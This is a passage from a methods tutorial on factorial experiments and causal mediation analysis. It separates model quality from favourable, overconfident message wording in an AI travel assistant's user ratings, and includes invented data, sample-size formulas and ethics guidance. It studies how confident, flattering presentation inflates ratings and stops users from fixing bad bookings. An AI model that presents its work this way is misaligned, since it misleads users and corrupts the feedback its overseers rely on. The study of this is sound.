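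*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a similar problem with cigarettes. A trial that compares people who smoke with people who quit can show how smoking affects heart attacks, but not directly how much of the harm comes from nicotine, because smokers get nicotine and the other toxins together. With nicotine-free cigarettes, researchers could test the two separately. These cigarettes are a thought experiment in the paper, but a software team can build its missing combinations, which are the old model with confident messages and the new model with plain ones.

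### A protocol with four conditions

Trials that vary two things independently are called *2×2 factorial trials*. For the travel assistant, one could work like this:

1. Give each participant a trip to book on a simulated airline site, with a date, a budget and an airport. A booking succeeds if it meets all three requirements.
2. Randomly assign each person to the weaker or the stronger model and, separately, to plain or favourable messages.
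3. Let the model finish the booking before a separate program writes the message. The plain message states what the assistant did and what it couldn't confirm. The favourable message contains the same facts but sounds warmer and more confident, and starts with the good news.
4. Record from the site's database whether the assistant's booking succeeded.
5. Ask the participant to rate the help from 1 to 7.
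6. Ask how likely they think it is, from 0% to 100%, that the booking meets their requirements.
7. Let them keep the booking, check it or replace it, and record whether they end up with a suitable one.
8. Show them the true result and ask for a second rating.

The rating comes before the question about belief because that question might make people doubt the booking. Reversing the order for a random half of the participants would show whether the order matters.

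The weaker model should be the one the team replaced. Deliberately impairing the new model, as Bodhwani and colleagues did with their agent, is a good way to check that the measures work, but it wouldn't explain why this team's ratings rose.

### A worked example

In this invented data set, participants keep whatever the assistant booked.

| | Weaker, plain | Weaker, favourable | Stronger, plain | Stronger, favourable |
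|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Average belief that the booking succeeded | 50% | 75% | 70% | 95% |
| Immediate rating | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Rating after the true result | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The effects on the immediate rating are

quality = 4.6 − 4.0 = 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6

presentation = 5.0 − 4.0 = 5.6 − 4.6 = 1.0

total = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6

Quality therefore accounts for 0.6 of the 1.6-point rise and presentation for the other 1.0. The split is simple because the stronger model adds 0.6 with either kind of message, and the favourable messages add 1.0 with either model.

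People who read plain messages judged their chances correctly on average. Favourable messages made people 25 points more confident without producing any more successful bookings, and the extra point in the ratings disappeared once people saw the result. The stronger model is still a real improvement, since it gets 20 more people in every 100 the right trip. (The second rating is open to outcome bias, so the team should read it alongside the success rate.)

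### When the effects interact

In a second invented data set, the old and new versions get the same ratings as before, but the other two combinations don't.

| | Plain | Favourable | Effect of presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Stronger | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Effect of quality | 1.0 | 0.2 | |

Starting from the old version, if the team counts the better model first, it attributes 1.0 to quality and 0.6 to presentation. If it counts the new messages first, it attributes 1.4 to presentation and only 0.2 to quality. Both pairs add up to 1.6, and nothing in the data favours either order.

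One response is to average each factor's effects. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, credit the statistician Frank Yates with defining a factor's *main effect* in the 1930s as the average of its effects at the two levels of the other factor. Here the main effects are 0.6 for quality and 1.0 for presentation, exactly as in the first data set. But these averages hide the most worrying result, that people who read favourable messages hardly notice a better model. Training on their ratings would do little to improve the bookings.

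Yates measured the interaction as half the difference between a factor's effects at the two levels of the other factor. For quality, that is (0.2 − 1.0)/2 = −0.4, compared with 0 in the first data set. The team should report the interaction and all four averages.

The relevant effect of quality depends on which messages the team plans to use. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, ask researchers to specify whether they want the effect of one treatment with or without the other. Here, the better model adds 0.2 to its ratings if the team keeps the favourable messages and 1.0 if it goes back to plain ones.

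The rating scale itself can also produce an interaction. On a seven-point scale, someone who would give the weaker model a 7 can't rate the stronger one any higher. The team should check how many people chose the top score before concluding that favourable messages hide differences in quality.

### When presentation changes what people do

Now suppose that people can replace an unsuitable booking. After a plain message, which mentions anything the assistant couldn't confirm, 40% of those with an unsuitable booking notice and fix it. After a favourable message, only 10% do. For the weaker model with plain messages, the share who end up with a suitable booking is

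50% + 40% of the other 50% = 70%

| People who end up with a suitable booking (invented) | Plain | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 70% | 55% |
| Stronger | 82% | 73% |

The old version left 70% of people with a suitable booking, and the new version leaves 73%. With plain messages, the new model would have reached 82%, so the favourable messages cancelled 9 of the 12 points it would have gained.

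The immediate ratings could still split neatly into 0.6 for quality and 1.0 for presentation. But the messages behind the 1.0 did more than change opinions, because they also stopped people from fixing their bookings. Presentation can also help, for example if a clearer message draws attention to a risky connection. A study that ends at the first rating will miss both the harm and the benefit.

### Did the messages work by changing beliefs?

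In the first data set, favourable messages raised both belief and ratings, but this does not show that they raised ratings *by* raising belief. Suppose the team finds that, among people in the same condition, those who are 10 points more confident give ratings 0.3 points higher. Favourable messages added 25 points of confidence, so belief would seem to explain 0.75 of the 1.0-point effect, leaving 0.25 for mood and everything else.

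This calculation is a simple form of *causal mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. With belief as the mediator, the part that passes through it is the average of

Y(favourable message, belief after a favourable message) − Y(favourable message, belief after a plain message)

where Y is the person's rating. The second term is the rating someone would give after a favourable message if they still had the belief that a plain message would have given them. Nobody can observe this, because the same person can't receive only the favourable message and only the plain one. Statisticians call it a *cross-world* quantity.

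Researchers can separate the effect that runs through belief from the rest only by making assumptions. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) sets out a widely used one, *sequential ignorability*. It requires the message to be as good as random, which random assignment guarantees. It also requires belief to be as good as random among people who got the same message and have the same recorded background. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this second condition, and the data can't directly test it.

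People who trust easily, for example, may be more confident about their booking and also rate everything higher. If 10 points of confidence really raise a rating by only 0.1, belief explains 0.25 of the presentation effect instead of 0.75.

Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The original researchers thought the reports affected tolerance of the rally by changing how much students cared about public order. But they had randomized which report students saw, not how much they cared about public order. Whichever report they saw, conservative students might have cared more about public order and, in some cases, been more sympathetic to the Klan.

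It would help to ask people how trusting they are before the study starts, so the team can compare people with similar answers. But this wouldn't account for things the message itself changes, such as mood. If a warm message improves people's mood, and a good mood raises both their confidence and their rating, the standard analysis can't isolate the effect of belief, even if the team measures mood perfectly.

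Showing that the messages changed beliefs isn't enough either. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, prove that, without further assumptions, such a result neither establishes nor rules out an effect through the mediator. An invented example shows how badly it can mislead:

| | Trusting half | Skeptical half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
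| Change in confidence after a favourable message | +40 | −10 | +15 |
| Effect of each point of confidence on the rating | 0 | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| Effect on the rating through belief | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The trusting half become more confident, but they rate the assistant on its manners. The skeptical half, who care about the result, dislike the sales talk and become less confident. Multiplying the average change in confidence by the average effect of confidence on ratings suggests that belief raised ratings by about 0.38, when it actually lowered them by 0.25. An average change of zero in confidence would be ambiguous too, unless the team could assume that the messages never raise some people's confidence while lowering other people's.

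### Showing some people the result first

Changing beliefs directly gives better evidence. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) describes a *parallel design*, in which researchers randomly split participants between two experiments. The first randomizes only the treatment, and the second also sets the mediator. The travel team could similarly show half the people in each condition the airline's record before their first rating. These people would know whether the booking succeeded, so the message could no longer raise their rating by misleading them about the outcome.

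Suppose favourable messages add 1.0 to ratings among people who haven't seen the record and 0.2 among people who have. Both figures come from random assignment, so the company can use them to estimate how much presentation would matter if it showed every customer the record.

To say that exactly 0.8 points "went through" belief, the team would also have to assume that learning the truth from a record affects a rating in the same way as coming to believe it unprompted, and that belief and presentation don't interact for any individual. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) explains that the two standard ways of dividing an effect generally give different answers when the treatment and the mediator interact.

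*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that randomization can't enforce the usual cross-world assumption and that no data can disprove it. A team that still wants to publish an estimate for the belief route should add a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strongly an unmeasured trait, such as trustingness, would have to affect both belief and ratings to change the conclusion. The comparison with and without the record is usually enough for deciding what to release.

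### How many people to recruit

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size if it exists. They combine this with a two-sided significance level of 5%, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula

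people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the team needs

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385 people per group

(MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives 389.) For average ratings, the formula is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. Half a standard deviation requires 7.85 × 2 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that is a difference of 0.6, the effect of quality in the first data set.

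Testing success takes about six times as many people as testing satisfaction. A larger improvement in success would narrow the gap, since detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 91 people per group, but a team can't assume the improvement will be that large.

Ratings need fewer participants than success rates do, so a team in a hurry will tend to study ratings, which it can measure with 126 people. If it also records success for those 126, it has only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. It will usually report that satisfaction improved and success didn't change significantly, and it would usually report the same thing if success had fallen from 50% to 40%. With groups this small, even identical observed success rates are compatible with a true difference of about 17 points in either direction.

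The team should therefore choose a sample size large enough to detect the smallest improvement in success that would matter to users. Naqvi and colleagues advise against using a small pilot study to estimate the expected effect. Morabito and colleagues based the sample size of their model-description experiment on a pilot with 18 people, and acknowledge that estimates from so few people are noisy.

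The study needs 770 people, or about 193 in each of the four conditions. The test of quality compares everyone who gets the stronger model with everyone who gets the weaker one, whichever message they read. As Kahan and colleagues explain, the team therefore multiplies 385 by the two levels of quality rather than by the four conditions. The same 770 people also provide the test of presentation.

That saving assumes that quality and presentation don't interact. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* notes that studying interactions often takes four times as many people as a comparable two-group trial. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the participants, so it is twice as uncertain as the difference in a two-group trial, and halving that uncertainty takes four times as many people. The team would need about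 3,080 participants to detect a 10-point interaction in success, but about 504 to detect an interaction of half a standard deviation in ratings.

Showing half the participants the airline's record also doubles the number of people the team needs. Those who see the record know whether they need a new booking, so the team can't use them to measure how messages affect what people do. To detect a 10-point effect on the bookings people end up with, the team needs 770 participants who haven't seen the record, or 1,540 altogether.

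### Missing answers and vulnerable users

A simulated booking takes one session, but a study of real trips takes months, and some people won't answer the last survey. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)*, the protocol for a trial of a digital weight-loss programme, allows for 35% of participants dropping out within six months. At the same dropout rate, the travel team would need to recruit about 1,185 people to get 770 complete sets of answers.

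Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias if those who drop out of the study differ from those who stay. Suppose 50 out of 100 bookings succeed, and everyone with a successful booking answers the survey but only half of the others do. Then 50 of the 75 respondents, or 67%, will report success. The airline's record avoids this bias because it covers everyone.

Nothing can replace a missing second rating, so the team should report how many are missing in each condition and test how much they could change the results. If 10% of a condition's second ratings are missing, filling them all in with 7s instead of 1s raises its average by 0.6 points, as much as the effect of quality in the first data set.

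A random sample may also contain too few vulnerable users to study. If 2% of users are especially easy to mislead, 770 participants will include about 15 of them, or about four per condition. The team should decide in advance which groups to examine, such as people who have never booked a flight online, then recruit extra members and randomize within each group. Detecting a 10-point effect in one group takes 770 people from that group. If being misled could seriously harm participants, such as people in a mental health crisis, the team should use simulated users and expert reviewers instead.

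### Blinding and honesty

To keep a model's reputation from affecting its ratings, Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding which model people are using or measuring their expectations and adjusting for them. The team can measure these expectations by asking everyone at the start how well they think the assistant will do.

Anyone who judges a result by hand should see the booking but not the message, and shouldn't know the condition. Whoever decides which participants to exclude shouldn't know the condition either. Morabito and colleagues checked for automated and careless participants without knowing which description each had read, and they replaced ten people before analyzing any results.

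The favourable messages may mislead some participants, but nobody will miss a real flight because the bookings are simulated. An ethics board should approve the plan, and the consent form should tell people that the researchers will hold back some details until the end. This may make participants warier than ordinary customers and so cause the study to underestimate the effect of presentation, but honest consent justifies that risk. Showing participants the true result will correct any false belief about the booking, but the team should also explain afterwards that it used different messages and chose the wording to influence them, and let them withdraw their data.

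With paying customers, the team should compare only messages it would defend as honest, and correct any error as soon as it finds one. It should also write down in advance what would make it stop, such as favourable messages leaving clearly more people with unsuitable bookings. In that case, it can drop those messages and keep comparing the models. Kahan and colleagues warn that people who join after such a change should be counted only in the comparison still running.

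### Reading the results

In this table, "quality" means the change from the weaker to the stronger model, and "presentation" means the change from plain to favourable messages.

| Result | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Quality raises success and ratings, and presentation does little | Users are happier because they get better results | Release the new model and check a sample of records regularly |
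| Quality raises success and ratings, and presentation raises only ratings | The rise in satisfaction has two sources | Keep the new model, use plain messages and report the two effects separately |
| Presentation raises confidence above the success rate, and its effect on ratings disappears after the true result | Favourable messages probably raise ratings by misleading people | Drop those messages, and don't train on immediate ratings |
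| Presentation raises ratings, confidence stays accurate, and the effect survives the true result | People like the manner of the help | Keep the messages if people still catch mistakes |
| Presentation raises ratings, but fewer people end up with a suitable booking | The messages lead people to make worse decisions | Withdraw them, even if overall success has risen |
| Presentation makes confidence more accurate, and more people end up with a suitable booking | The messages inform people | Keep them and count the gain as real |
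| Quality raises success but not ratings | Users can't see the improvement | Release the new model and show users the evidence |
| Quality raises ratings much less with favourable messages | Presentation may hide differences in quality, or ratings may have reached the top of the scale | Check the share of top scores, and collect training data with plain messages |
| Ratings rise, and the range for success includes both a useful gain and a serious loss | The study is too small to judge success | Recruit more people before making claims about results |
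| The average looks good, but one group does worse | The benefit doesn't extend to everyone | Hold back the release for that group and repeat the test with more of its members, or with simulated users if the risk is serious |
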